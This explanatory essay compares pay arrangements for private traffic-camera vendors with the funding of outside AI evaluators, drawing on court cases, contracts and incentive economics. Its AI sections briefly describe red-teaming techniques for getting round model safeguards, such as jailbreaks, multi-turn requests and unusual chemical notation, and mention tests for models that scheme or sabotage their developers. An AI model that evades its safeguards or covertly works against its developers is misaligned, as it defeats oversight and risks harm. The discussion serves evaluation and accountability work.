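# Payment in outsourced traffic-camera enforcement, and its lessons for paying AI evaluators

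## How traffic cameras and AI models are inspected under contract

Automated traffic enforcement uses cameras to record vehicles that run red lights or break speed limits, so that the owner or driver can be ticketed by mail. In most American cities that use the cameras, a private vendor supplies and usually operates the equipment, and a police officer or other official approves the tickets. Jackson, Mississippi, installed the first red-light cameras in the United States in 1992. By September 2011, about 693 local governments had cameras or were installing them, according to *Caution* (Madsen and Baxandall 2011), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund.

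AI developers have also begun to let outsiders inspect their work. These outsiders, called AI evaluators, test models or audit developers' safety practices. They include private firms, non-profits and government institutes.

Camera vendors and AI evaluators differ mainly in who pays them. The enforcing agency pays the camera vendor, and the drivers under inspection are not party to the contract. Verra Mobility (2026), one of the main vendors, cites its contracts with New York City's transport department when describing the risk of relying on a few large customers. AI evaluators often get their money from the developers they inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

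### One red-light ticket, from sensor to fine

Camera enforcement in Aventura, Florida, is unusually well documented because the Florida Supreme Court described how the city and its vendor divided the work in *Jimenez v. State* (2018). A camera had recorded a driver, Luis Torres Jimenez, turning right on red where a sign forbade it. He did not dispute the turn, but challenged how much of the work the city could hand to the vendor, American Traffic Solutions (now trading as Verra Mobility).

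A sensor, often a pair of wire loops in the road surface, has to register the car before it enters the intersection. If the first photograph shows the car already inside, nobody can be sure that it entered on red. *Red Light Camera Systems Operational Guidelines* (2005), the manual of the US highway and traffic-safety agencies (FHWA and NHTSA), says the city should not issue a ticket in that case. *Red-Light Safety Cameras*, a company diagram from Verra Mobility, lists what a current system records: three photographs (the car behind the line, the car in the intersection, the driver), a close-up of the plate, a twelve-second video, and a log of how long the yellow and red lights lasted.

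The city and the vendor can both affect the number of violations before anyone looks at a picture. City engineers set the signal timing, and a shorter yellow produces more violations. The vendor usually installs the sensor. The city and vendor may choose the intersection together, or one of them may make the final decision.

The vendor's staff see the images next. Aventura's cameras produced about 8,000 images a month. The vendor sorted roughly 5,000 into a "working" database for the police and 3,000 into another that officers did not normally use for ticketing. Its staff checked that the camera had not misfired, the plate was legible and the signal data were present. They also looked at the stills and video, frame by frame if necessary, and obtained the owner's details from state records.

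A written questionnaire covered the harder calls. The vendor drafted most of the possible answers, and the city, Aventura, chose among them. One item defined where the intersection begins. The vendor offered the painted stop line, the extended line of the kerb, the crosswalk, or whichever of these the tyres would reach first, and Aventura chose the stop line. That choice alone settles some cases, because a car whose front tyres cross the stop line on green has not run the light.

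A vendor could distort the screening by forwarding weak cases or holding back real ones. Aventura told its vendor to forward any image that was doubtful or that the rules did not cover. The vendor also had to log a reason for every image it held back, and a police sergeant periodically looked through those reasons. The sergeant testified that reviewing every image would have overwhelmed the city.

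A police officer must approve each notice. The officer logs in, reviews the photographs and video, and clicks "accept", which puts the officer's electronic signature and badge number on the notice. Aventura's officers approved 65 to 70 per cent of the images they reviewed. If they reviewed all 5,000, that makes about 3,250 to 3,500 tickets a month out of 8,000 images. The appeal court took the approval rate as proof that the officers did not approve images automatically, which seems fair. The rate is weaker evidence about the vendor's accuracy, because the vendor had been told to pass on doubtful images.

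An officer who has a long queue or trusts the vendor too much can still approve a bad ticket. FHWA and NHTSA recommend two separate internal reviews of each violation, plus periodic audits of a random sample by trained officers. Such an independent repeat check is called a back-check.

The vendor then takes over again. In Aventura it printed and mailed the notices and sent electronic copies of citations to the clerk of courts. Some states hold the registered owner responsible and need only a picture of the plate, while others require a photograph that identifies the driver. A misread plate or an outdated address at this stage sends the notice to the wrong person.

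Whether people pay camera tickets depends partly on how hard someone pursues them. Vendors commonly offer to handle collection, and state law determines what happens to people who ignore the notice. In Florida, an unpaid notice becomes a traffic citation. Los Angeles had little power to enforce its camera tickets, which Madsen and Baxandall give as the main reason the city decided to cancel its programme.

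A driver can contest the ticket. The vendor helps supply the evidence, and a court may ask for maintenance logs to show that the camera was working. Who reviews the objection first varies. When FLHSMV, Florida's motor vehicle department, asked local governments in 2018 who reviewed contested notices, the possible answers included police officers, civilian government staff and employees of the vendor, who would be judging their own company's work.

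The county court dismissed Jimenez's citation, and an appeals court reversed the dismissal. The Florida Supreme Court then ruled for the city, holding that a vendor may review images for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause for a ticket.

### How cities pay the vendor

Vendor contracts fall into four main types. Most of the examples come from Madsen and Baxandall, who campaign against tying vendors' pay to the number of tickets but take their figures largely from the contracts. The prices are from 2011 or earlier unless a later date appears.

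Suffolk County, New York, gave its vendor half the revenue from its red-light cameras. Baton Rouge, Louisiana, kept 65 per cent of a fine if the driver paid on the first notice and 55 per cent if collection took a second notice, so its vendor received a larger share when drivers were slow to pay.

In the simplest version, the vendor earns a fixed sum for each ticket. Washington, D.C., added a bulk version to an existing flat fee in 2005 because it expected new camera deployments to increase the volume of work. Once the monthly total passed 53,750 tickets, the vendor earned roughly $20,000 for each further bundle of 2,500, or about $8 a ticket.

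Sacramento, California, paid Redflex, another large vendor, a flat monthly fee for each direction of traffic it monitored, regardless of the number of tickets. At the first 20 intersections, the fee was between $3,750 and $4,200, depending on the number of lanes and the type of violation. For additional directions at new intersections, it was $4,750 to $5,050.

Some fees are flat only up to a set number of citations. Under the City of Bellevue's *Photo Enforcement Services Agreement* (2025), the city, in Washington State, pays Verra Mobility $3,750 a month for each red-light camera, plus $5 for each citation beyond that camera's first 400 in the month. Part of the $5 presumably covers processing and postage, which the monthly fee includes, but Verra is still paid per ticket above the threshold. The city alone decides what counts as a violation.

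Under a **cost-neutral contract**, the city owes a flat fee but can defer or reduce it when ticket revenue falls short. Citrus Heights, California, kept the first $8,500 it collected each month to cover its own expenses and put only the rest towards invoices from its vendor, Redflex. The city therefore had $3,500 available for Redflex in a month when it collected $12,000, and nothing when it collected $8,000.

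Cost-neutral contracts treat unpaid balances differently. In Tallahassee, Florida, ticket revenue went first to the vendor's invoices, and the vendor could not collect any deficit left when the contract ended. In Ventura, California, the vendor could keep collecting from ticket receipts for twelve months after the contract ended. In both cities, the vendor bore some of the risk that an intersection would produce too few tickets to cover its invoices.

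FHWA and NHTSA advised governments in 2005 to avoid paying by the number of citations, and some states have banned the practice.

### What AI evaluators do

Developers of the most capable AI models generally test them in two stages. They first test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it can, they add safeguards and test whether those hold. Outside evaluators may take part in either stage, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum is the developers' industry body, so it describes the practice from their side.

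A capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator might ask it questions about laboratory procedures or give it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a practice computer system. Evaluators also build their own tests. The non-profit METR has task suites that measure how well a model can do AI research by itself, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's or user's intentions. Sometimes the evaluator only repeats the developer's test, which is most useful when the model scored just below a danger threshold.

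Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or misbehave. A red-teamer may write a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safety training) or spread a forbidden request over a long conversation. Chemists can refer to a compound by an unusual notation if the safeguards would detect its common name. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill.

An AI audit covers the developer as well as its model. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might check whether the developer protects its model against theft, how it uses unreleased systems internally, and whether it follows its own safety policy. Few such audits exist so far. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models among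 the first to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

These jobs need different access. For a capability test the evaluator may want a version of the model with few safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that does not know. A red-teamer needs the safeguards in place, as they will be for the public. An auditor needs documents, logs and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues sort access to the system itself into levels:

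- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written intermediate reasoning.
- White-box access opens the model completely, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

They list training data, source code, internal records and permission to retrain the model separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

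In January 2026 most AI evaluators had only black-box access. They often had only days for testing, and rarely more than a few weeks. Some found that the developer had updated the model partway through testing, which invalidated their earlier results. The developer also had much of the say over the scope of the test and what the evaluator could publish, whereas drivers have no such control over a traffic camera.

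The developer is usually the first to use the results. It may fix a flaw, add a safeguard or delay a release, and it may summarise the findings in a system card, the public report that accompanies a new model. British and American government institutes have found problems before release that developers then addressed. Regulators, insurers, investors and corporate customers could also use the results if they had access to them. Most AI evaluations have no one like the Aventura police officer, who examines each finding and has the authority to act on it. Even the standard for passing a test is often unstated.

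### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an inspector's report of a violation or flaw that does not exist. One example is a ticket issued to a driver whose front tyres crossed the stop line on green. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a bioweapons test that may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. An evaluator who relied on it could report a model as dangerous when it had only that general knowledge.

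A false negative is a real violation or flaw that goes unreported. In traffic enforcement, this happens when a driver runs the light and the vendor sets the image aside. One of the appeal judges in Jimenez's case accepted that some possible violators would escape this way, and compared them to speeders who never get a ticket. An AI evaluator makes the same kind of error by concluding that a model cannot help with an attack when an untried jailbreak would have made it help.

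Wrongful findings are easier to discover than missed ones. A driver with a wrong ticket has a reason and a procedure to contest it, and a developer can likewise dispute a finding about its own model. Drivers who escape a ticket have no reason to report it. A missed flaw in a model may surface only after release, when many more people are trying to break it. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

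## How a pay formula changes what an inspector reports

Most ways of paying an inspector fit the formula F + bN, where F is a fixed sum, N is the number of findings the inspector reports, and b is what the inspector gains by reporting one more. Under Sacramento's flat monthly fee, b is zero. Suffolk County's vendor received no fixed sum, and b was half the revenue from each ticket. In Bellevue, b is zero up to the monthly threshold and $5 per citation above it. A cost-neutral contract resembles a flat fee, but b is positive in months when fines are too low to cover the vendor's invoice. After Citrus Heights had covered its own expenses, every further dollar in fines went to Redflex until the city had paid the invoice.

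N includes every reported finding, correct or not, so a positive b gives the inspector a reason to report violations that never happened (false positives). b can also be negative, if a client who dislikes the findings takes its business elsewhere, which gives the inspector a reason to leave out real violations (false negatives). When b is zero, neither error raises the inspector's pay. Checking still costs money, though, so an inspector on a fixed fee keeps more of it by checking less.

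### What careless review is worth to a camera vendor

In this invented example, a camera flags 1,000 events in a month, of which 800 are real violations and 200 are errors. The vendor earns $60 a ticket, and the police approve every event it forwards. Careful review costs the vendor $2 an event and rejects all 200 errors, while careless review costs nothing and lets 150 of them through. The vendor forwards all 800 violations either way.

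| | Careful review | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tickets | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong tickets | 0 | 150 |
| Fees at $60 a ticket | $48,000 | $57,000 |
| Cost of review | $2,000 | $0 |
| Vendor keeps, per-ticket pay | $46,000 | $57,000 |
| Vendor keeps, flat fee | F − $2,000 | F |

Carelessness makes the vendor an extra $11,000, or $73.33 for each of the 150 wrong tickets. Careful review pays only if the vendor expects to lose more than that per wrong ticket. If the city catches one wrong ticket in ten, the penalty for each one it catches has to exceed $733. Under a flat fee, carelessness saves the vendor $2,000 of work but brings in no extra revenue, so the expected loss per wrong ticket only has to exceed $13.33, and the penalty $133.

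The difference between $73.33 and $13.33 is the $60 fee. In general, the expected penalty has to exceed the fee, b, plus the review cost the vendor saves per wrong ticket. A clawback, which makes the vendor repay the fee on a ticket that proves wrong, is far too small by itself. If the city catches one in ten wrong tickets, the clawback costs the vendor an average of $6 per wrong ticket.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive a similar threshold for an officer who frames innocent people on purpose. If the state catches a fraction q of the framings, takes back the reward and adds a fine f, the highest reward that still deters framing is qf/(1 − q). With a $60 reward and one framing in ten caught, the fine has to be at least $540, so an officer who is caught loses at least $600, including the returned reward. The other $133 of the $733 comes from saved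 review work, which is not a factor for their officer.

Police approval does not fully remove the vendor's incentive to be careless. Even if the officer rejected all 150 bad images, the careless vendor would earn $48,000 and the careful one $46,000. To remove the incentive, the city would also have to charge the vendor for images that the police reject.

Penalties can also be too high, because many images are doubtful. If a wrong ticket costs the vendor $80 on average, the vendor profits from forwarding any image with more than a one-in-four chance of showing a real violation. At $600, the chance has to exceed nine in ten. Under a flat fee, forwarding an image earns nothing, so any penalty for wrong tickets gives the vendor a reason to hold back every doubtful image. A city that fines its vendor for wrong tickets therefore has to check the discarded images too, as Aventura's sergeant did.

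Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, model this trade-off for a police officer who splits a fixed budget between patrols and investigations. The officer gets a bonus for each cleared case and faces an expected penalty for each wrongful conviction, equal to the size of the penalty times the chance of a review. Stiffer penalties lead the officer to investigate more and patrol less, which can spare innocent people but allows more theft. Where accountability starts out very low, though, raising it reduces both theft and wrongful convictions, because careless investigations had been letting thieves go. Adamson and Rentschler also find that the clearance rate (the share of cases that end in punishment) can rise along with theft and wrongful punishment. A city that judged its vendor by the number of tickets could likewise mistake a rising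 count for better enforcement.

### The case for letting enforcers keep the fine

The classic argument for a large b is that it removes the incentive to take bribes. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed that private firms and individuals should investigate and prosecute offences, including crimes. Enforcers would keep the entire fine if they succeeded and reimburse the defendant's legal expenses if they didn't, which works as a penalty on failed findings.

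Suppose the fine is $100 and an inspector earns $60 for reporting a violation. Any bribe between $60 and $100 leaves both the inspector and the offender better off, because the inspector gets more than the reward for reporting and the offender pays less than the fine. If the inspector instead earns the full $100 for reporting, no bribe can leave both better off.

Their other remedy acts on F. A government can pay wages so high that an inspector has too much to lose by taking a bribe. If a bribe is worth $1,000 and the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and dismissed, the job has to be worth over $10,000 more than the next-best one. The government can recover some of the expense by charging new inspectors an entrance fee. Becker and Stigler preferred the first approach, which "rewards success", in a phrase quoted by Adamson and Rentschler.

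Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, concluded that private firms would enforce the law too much if governments adopted the proposal. They assumed that many firms competed and that the fine went to whichever firm first caught and convicted the offender. They also assumed that private and public enforcers had the same costs, that fines cost nothing to collect, and, to begin with, that nobody convicted the innocent.

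A high fine deters offenders, but when private firms keep the fines, it also sets their reward for catching people. Suppose an offence does $100 of harm. The government could catch every offender and charge $100, or catch one in ten and charge $1,000. The second option deters about as well and saves most of the cost of catching people. But competing firms that earn $1,000 per conviction will spend up to that amount to get one more. They catch more than one offender in ten, and society bears the expense that the high fine was meant to avoid.

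Landes and Posner compared private firms with an ideal public agency, so they did not conclude that public enforcement is better in practice. They thought a comparison with real agencies would need a theory of how those agencies behave.

They also saw a benefit in letting public officials ignore some violations. Legislators can rarely describe exactly the conduct they want to stop, so most laws also forbid some harmless acts. Police can overlook these, but a firm whose income comes from fines has no reason to. At $60 a ticket, the vendor earns as much from a car that creeps over the stop line just after the light changes as from one that speeds through several seconds later. A bounty for flaws in AI models has the same weakness if it pays the same for a trivial flaw as for a dangerous one.

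Private enforcement works best, on their account, when the offender is easy to find. The victim of a broken contract, for example, knows who broke it and can sue. The penalty doesn't have to be very high to make up for offenders who escape, so there is no inflated reward to chase. Red-light cameras fall in between, since a camera records most violations at its own intersection and none anywhere else.

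Small rewards can also supplement public enforcement. The US government then paid tax informers up to 10 per cent of the extra tax collected through their tips. Landes and Posner explain the low rate as a way to limit over-enforcement, because a larger share would have drawn many more people into informing. This supports setting b above zero but well below the full value of the finding.

### Invented offences

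If enforcers can make mistakes or lie, Landes and Posner list four ways that one paid per conviction can earn more: inventing an offence, prosecuting the wrong person for a real one, luring someone into offending, or letting an attempted crime go ahead because the completed crime carries a heavier penalty.

They doubted that private enforcers would frame or entrap people more often than public ones. True claims are usually easier to prove than false ones, so framing someone is normally unprofitable, and courts accept entrapment as a defence. Public police commit the same abuses, and a private enforcer who pays for failed cases may be quicker than the police to drop weak ones.

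Most of this relies on defendants contesting the accusation. Someone accused of a serious crime has strong reason to, but a driver with a $100 ticket may lose more in time and wages by contesting it than by paying. If the driver pays, the vendor loses nothing from a wrong ticket. Entrapment is also hard to prove, since a driver who runs a red light may not know that the yellow was unusually short. An AI developer, by contrast, has the staff and money to dispute a false report about its model, so Landes and Posner's optimism about false findings applies better to AI bounties than to traffic cameras.

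### Why a camera that works earns less

A camera vendor paid per ticket loses revenue whenever a camera's presence leads a driver to stop. Competing enforcers would ignore this loss, because each has only a tiny effect on the total number of offences. But a camera vendor is the only enforcer at its intersections, so it cannot ignore the loss.

Suppose 1,000 drivers a month run red lights and the vendor catches half of them, issuing 500 tickets. If it spends more to catch 60 per cent, and drivers hear about it and the number of violators falls to 800, the vendor issues only 480 tickets and its revenue falls despite the extra spending. Landes and Posner show that a sole enforcer would therefore enforce less than competing firms would. In their model this is better, because competing firms enforce too much.

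In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1979) compared competing and sole private enforcers with a public agency, and argued that the prospect of lower revenue can keep private enforcers from monitoring heavily. This is a problem when a city wants as few violations as possible. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on enforcers who earn a reward per detection, strengthens Polinsky's argument. It argues that some levels of monitoring may be unattainable because the enforcer foresees that strong deterrence will cut its income.

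If a vendor is paid $60 a ticket and violations at an intersection fall from 800 to 400 a month, its monthly fees fall from $48,000 to $24,000, while the camera costs about the same to run. The vendor earns the most where drivers never learn to avoid tickets, such as on a road used mostly by one-time visitors. Under a flat fee, its income does not depend on whether drivers learn, as long as the city keeps the camera.

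### Inspectors who can take bribes

Bribes give an inspector a reason to look for violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take a bribe not to report it. They asked which pay scheme works best when society cares about corruption, pollution and the cost of enforcement.

Mookherjee and Png found that a heavier penalty for corruption can increase pollution. An inspector can only collect a bribe after catching a factory polluting. If the penalty makes bribes less profitable, the inspector has less reason to look, and a factory that expects fewer inspections may pollute more. They still conclude that society should wipe out bribery, because it is an inefficient way to get inspectors to work. They propose making the reward for reporting worth more to the inspector than a bribe. Motta (2009), in *Ex-ante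 and Ex-post Corruption*, also favours raising a tax inspector's bonus over raising the penalty.

The case for a large b is strong here partly because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, Mookherjee and Png consider only bribery and assume that the state can set fines as high as it likes. Once officers can also frame innocent people, and nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, a single reward generally cannot prevent both bribery and framing. The reward has to be high enough that reporting pays better than a bribe, but low enough that framing is unprofitable. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best reward is at one of these two thresholds, so the state usually has to tolerate either some bribery or some abuse of innocent people.

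Abuse of innocent people also weakens deterrence. In a numerical example from Polinsky and Shavell, offenders have an 11 per cent chance of being caught and the fine is $10,000, so the expected cost of an offence is $1,100. If offenders can buy their way out for $7,000, the expected cost falls to $770. If innocent people also face a 3.3 per cent chance that an officer will threaten to frame them and demand $7,000, obeying the law has an expected cost of $231, and offending costs only $539 more. Wrong camera tickets have the same effect, because drivers gain less by stopping at a red light if they may get a ticket anyway.

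A driver has almost no chance to bribe a camera vendor, because the vendor's staff review the images before the driver knows about the ticket. The strongest argument for bounties, that they discourage bribery, therefore matters little for cameras. It matters more for AI evaluators, who often know the developer well and want to work for it again.

### Work that nobody counts

A reward for one task can draw effort away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers who earn bonuses for their pupils' test scores. They may teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

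Their model uses the same kind of pay rule, a fixed sum F plus a reward for measured results at rate b. F only determines how the two sides divide the gains, while b determines how the worker spends time. The model assumes that the worker can move effort freely between tasks and is willing to do some work without a bonus.

In one version, a homeowner hires a home-improvement contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all effort into speed, and a penalty leads the contractor to neglect it. With neither, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best payment for speed, b, is therefore zero, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk.

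In camera enforcement, tickets are easy to count, but the care taken in issuing them is harder to measure. The flaws an AI evaluator reports are just as easy to count, but when an evaluator reports none, the client can hardly tell whether the search was thorough or lazy.

The result assumes that the worker will do some good work without a bonus. The vendor in the camera example would not, because it gains $2,000 by skipping the review. Under a flat fee, the city would still need back-checks and an expected penalty above $13.33 to make the vendor careful.

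Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain when a positive b makes sense. Commercial builders often have financial incentives to meet deadlines, and home renovators rarely do, even though delays can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can safely reward speed. Similarly, factories that pay workers per piece often inspect the pieces closely. A reward per finding is safest when someone reliably checks each finding.

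A client can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak incentives. A city could pay one firm for keeping its cameras running and another a flat fee for reviewing the images. An AI developer could pay outside testers for each flaw they find and pay auditors a fixed fee.

### When a finding costs the evaluator its next contract

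The fee in the contract is only part of b. Suppose an AI evaluator is paid a flat fee, and renewing the contract would be worth $1 million to it. If each serious finding cuts the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points, each one costs the evaluator $100,000 in expected income. So b is minus $100,000, even though the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

An evaluator that cared only about money would hide the finding unless it expected to lose more than $100,000 by doing so. If one hidden finding in ten were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million. Losing the renewal would not be enough, because the renewal was never certain and so was worth less than $1 million. The chance of discovery may well be lower than one in ten, since missed flaws are harder to discover than falsely reported ones.

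The loss of repeat business works much like a bribe, except that it is legal and nobody has to propose it, because the evaluator only has to guess how the developer will react. In principle, a bounty of $100,000 for each serious finding would cancel the effect. But the right amount would be hard to set, because nobody outside the developer knows how much a finding reduces the chance of renewal, and too large a bounty would make b positive and reward false findings. A bonus for results that a back-check confirms would avoid some of this by tying pay to accuracy.

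Repeat business can instead encourage an inspector to report more. A city that wants revenue may renew its camera vendor's contract because the vendor issues many tickets, which gives even a flat fee a positive b. Some AI developers may likewise rehire an evaluator because it finds serious flaws before release. The size and sign of b therefore depend on what the client wants from the inspection. Economists have tested how strongly other paid inspectors respond to such pressures.

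## Yellow-light timing and who shortened it

A vendor paid per ticket would profit from a shorter yellow light, and so would a city that keeps the fines. But the engineers who set the timing start from a standard formula.

### How engineers time a yellow

When a light turns yellow, drivers far from the intersection can stop, while those close to it have to keep going. The yellow should last long enough for anyone who cannot stop comfortably to reach the stop line before the red. On a level road, the formula for its length in seconds is:

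Y = t + v/(2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed of the traffic, and a is the rate at which a driver can comfortably slow down. Common values are 1 second for t and 10 feet per second squared for a. At 45 mph, which is 66 feet per second, the formula gives 1 + 66/20, or 4.3 seconds.

A driver at that speed needs 284 feet to stop, 66 while reacting and 218 while braking. A car that keeps going covers the same distance in 4.3 seconds. Drivers more than 284 feet away can stop, and closer drivers can reach the line in time.

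The Institute of Transportation Engineers, a professional body, put the formula in its 1965 handbook as a minimum length for yellow lights, according to its slides (ITE 2023). A 1982 manual added a term for slopes, because cars take longer to stop downhill.

The engineer's most important choice is which speed to assume when calculating the yellow. It can be the posted limit or a measured speed, usually the 85th percentile, the speed that 85 per cent of free-flowing traffic does not exceed. A table in Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval* includes a method that adds 7 mph to the limit and rounds up to the next multiple of five. For a 45 mph limit, this method assumes 55 mph and gives a yellow of 5.1 seconds on level road, compared with 4.3 seconds using the limit itself. The federal manual on traffic signals recommends between 3 and 6 seconds and otherwise leaves the length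 to engineering practice.

### What half a second adds

If a city cuts the 4.3-second yellow to 3.8 seconds, a car at 45 mph covers only 251 feet before the red, but its driver still needs 284 feet to stop comfortably. A driver who is between those two distances from the line when the light turns yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Engineers call this 33-foot stretch a dilemma zone. The Florida Senate's *Traffic Control* (2013) explains that a properly timed yellow eliminates the dilemma zone, which is common where yellows are short or traffic is fast.

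Drivers in the zone have only poor alternatives to running the red. A driver at the near end could stop by braking about 18 per cent harder than is comfortable, and one at the far end could beat the red by averaging 51 mph. A driver who continues at 45 mph enters the intersection up to half a second after the light turns red.

If 600 cars an hour use a lane, one passes every six seconds, so half a second of traffic contains one-twelfth of a car on average. With 30 signal cycles an hour, about 2.5 cars an hour will be in the dilemma zone when the light turns yellow. If none of them stop, cutting the yellow by half a second adds 2.5 violations an hour in each lane, which would bring a vendor $150 at $60 a ticket. Some drivers will brake hard, so the true figures are probably lower.

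### Evidence from longer yellows

Georgia passed a law in 2009 requiring longer yellow lights, and violations fell by 80 to 90 per cent in many of its cities, according to WTSP's *Florida quietly shortened yellow light standards & lengths* (2013). The investigation, by a Tampa Bay television station, also reported similar falls in two Florida towns and cited research suggesting that cutting yellow time by half a second can double the number of camera tickets. *Seven Red Flags in ATE Contracts*, a critical review of camera contracts by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, reports a smaller effect, with longer yellows reducing red-light running by up to 50 per cent.

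A doubling of tickets is plausible. Two camera intersections in Newark, New Jersey, produced 3,652 tickets in their first month, according to the New Jersey Department of Transportation's *Report on Red-Light Traffic Control Signal Monitoring Systems*. That is about 2.5 an hour at each intersection, and the half-second cut would add roughly as many in one busy lane.

The Newark figures also show why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. By the 36th month, tickets at the two intersections had fallen by 83 per cent, to 619. At another 22 intersections in New Jersey, they fell by 61 per cent in two years. The state had not ordered longer yellows, so drivers had presumably learned to stop. That may also explain some of Georgia's improvement, and neither WTSP nor the Fines and Fees Justice Center compares the results with intersections where yellows stayed the same.

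Longer yellows may also prevent crashes. The Florida House of Representatives' *Traffic Control Signals* (2011) says a Texas Transportation Institute study found that one extra second of yellow reduced collisions by 40 per cent in three Texas cities, but it cites a news website rather than the study. WTSP quotes the same percentage from a federal report, but only for severe crashes related to red lights, so the 40 per cent may not apply to collisions in general.

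Charles Territo, a spokesman for American Traffic Solutions, argued that drivers get used to longer yellows and go back to running red lights. WTSP found as much evidence against this as for it. The Florida House staff also cite a 1987 study that linked longer yellows to more rear-end collisions but fewer right-angle ones, which are usually more severe. New Jersey's transport department objects for a different reason in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, arguing that drivers are safer when every town times its signals by the same rule. That supports applying a formula consistently, but it does not justify using a low speed in it.

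### Chicago's 2.9-second tickets

In 2014 Chicago issued about 77,000 tickets on which the recorded yellow light lasted 2.9 seconds, just under the recommended federal minimum. At $100 each, the fines totaled $7.7 million. DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014) reported the count, which came from the city's transport department.

Chicago issued 77,000 additional red-light tickets because it changed its rule for issuing them. The city did not change its signals, although ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* attributes the tickets to shorter yellows. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) reports that, at the city's request, Redflex, the vendor until early 2014, rejected every event with a recorded yellow under 3 seconds. When Xerox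 took over, the city told it to accept yellows of 2.9 seconds and above.

The city defended the new threshold by pointing to an electrical industry standard that lets signal timers deviate by a tenth of a second. Xerox's equipment also kept only the first decimal place, so it could record a yellow of 2.999 seconds as 2.9. Neither point explains why the city changed its rule when it changed vendors. The standard dated from 2008 or earlier, when the city still had Redflex reject these events.

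Joseph Ferguson, the inspector general, was not troubled by the tickets. "There wasn't a change in yellow light times themselves", he said in a television interview quoted in Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014). With an extra tenth of a second of yellow, only drivers who crossed the line within a tenth of a second of the red would have avoided running the light. Under the old rule, though, Chicago would have issued none of the 77,000 tickets. Some city hearing officers dismissed them, and in September 2014 the transport department told Xerox to stop processing them. The city then agreed to return to the old 3-second rule.

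Xerox earned nothing extra from these tickets, because Chicago paid it a flat rate for each camera system. Redflex had also received fixed monthly fees of $3,250 to $5,000 per system. The city made the decision and collected the fines.

The inspector general was investigating a separate allegation. In July 2014 the *Chicago Tribune* had reported sudden jumps in ticket numbers at 12 intersections and suggested faulty equipment, human tampering or both. The inspector general concluded from interviews and maintenance records that the city had not changed yellow times to increase violations there. The *Tribune* had also reported that yellows at one intersection varied between 3 and 4.08 seconds. The inspector general accepted the city's explanation that the light for traffic going straight had a four-second yellow and the right-turn arrow a three-second one.

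It would have been hard for a vendor to secretly shorten a yellow light in Chicago. Its cameras recorded the signal but could not control it, and its staff needed city workers to open the cabinets that held the timers. The inspector general found no work orders for such access around the time of the jumps. Each signal also had a monitor that would set the lights flashing red in every direction if a yellow fell below 2.7 seconds.

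Deliberate changes to the cameras are harder to rule out. At one intersection, the minimum speed that triggered the camera had dropped from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph, which produced 1,618 extra tickets in about seven weeks. Nobody could say who had changed it or why. Nine of the 12 jumps remained unexplained, partly because Xerox had erased Redflex's maintenance records when it reused the computers. The inspector general saw no evidence that the city or Redflex had manipulated the system to increase violations, but could not rule it out.

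Redflex's largest known error reduced the number of tickets. A sensor in one right-turn lane was broken for most of four and a half years, and the city may have missed 45,444 violations as a result. Redflex's technicians apparently knew, because they skipped that lane in their monthly tests. The company was paid a flat fee, so it gained nothing by repairing the sensor, whereas per-ticket pay would have given it a strong reason to do so.

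### New Jersey's 2012 suspension

New Jersey suspended camera tickets at 63 intersections on 19 June 2012 because two rules for timing yellow lights conflicted. The law that authorised the cameras required towns to base yellow times on the actual speed of approaching traffic, but the state's engineers used the posted limit, as they did at other signals. Towns had to measure speeds and certify that their yellow lights complied with the law.

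According to the New Jersey Department of Transportation, none of the 63 intersections needed a longer yellow. The state lifted the suspension on 25 July and allowed towns to issue the tickets they had held back. The towns did the certifying themselves, and they had an interest in this result because they kept part of each fine.

Declan O'Scanlon, a state legislator who opposed the programme, brought in an engineer who examined six camera locations and judged the yellow light too short at four of them. WHYY's *O'Scanlon calls N.J. red-light camera program a 'mess'* reported the findings about a week after the suspension ended.

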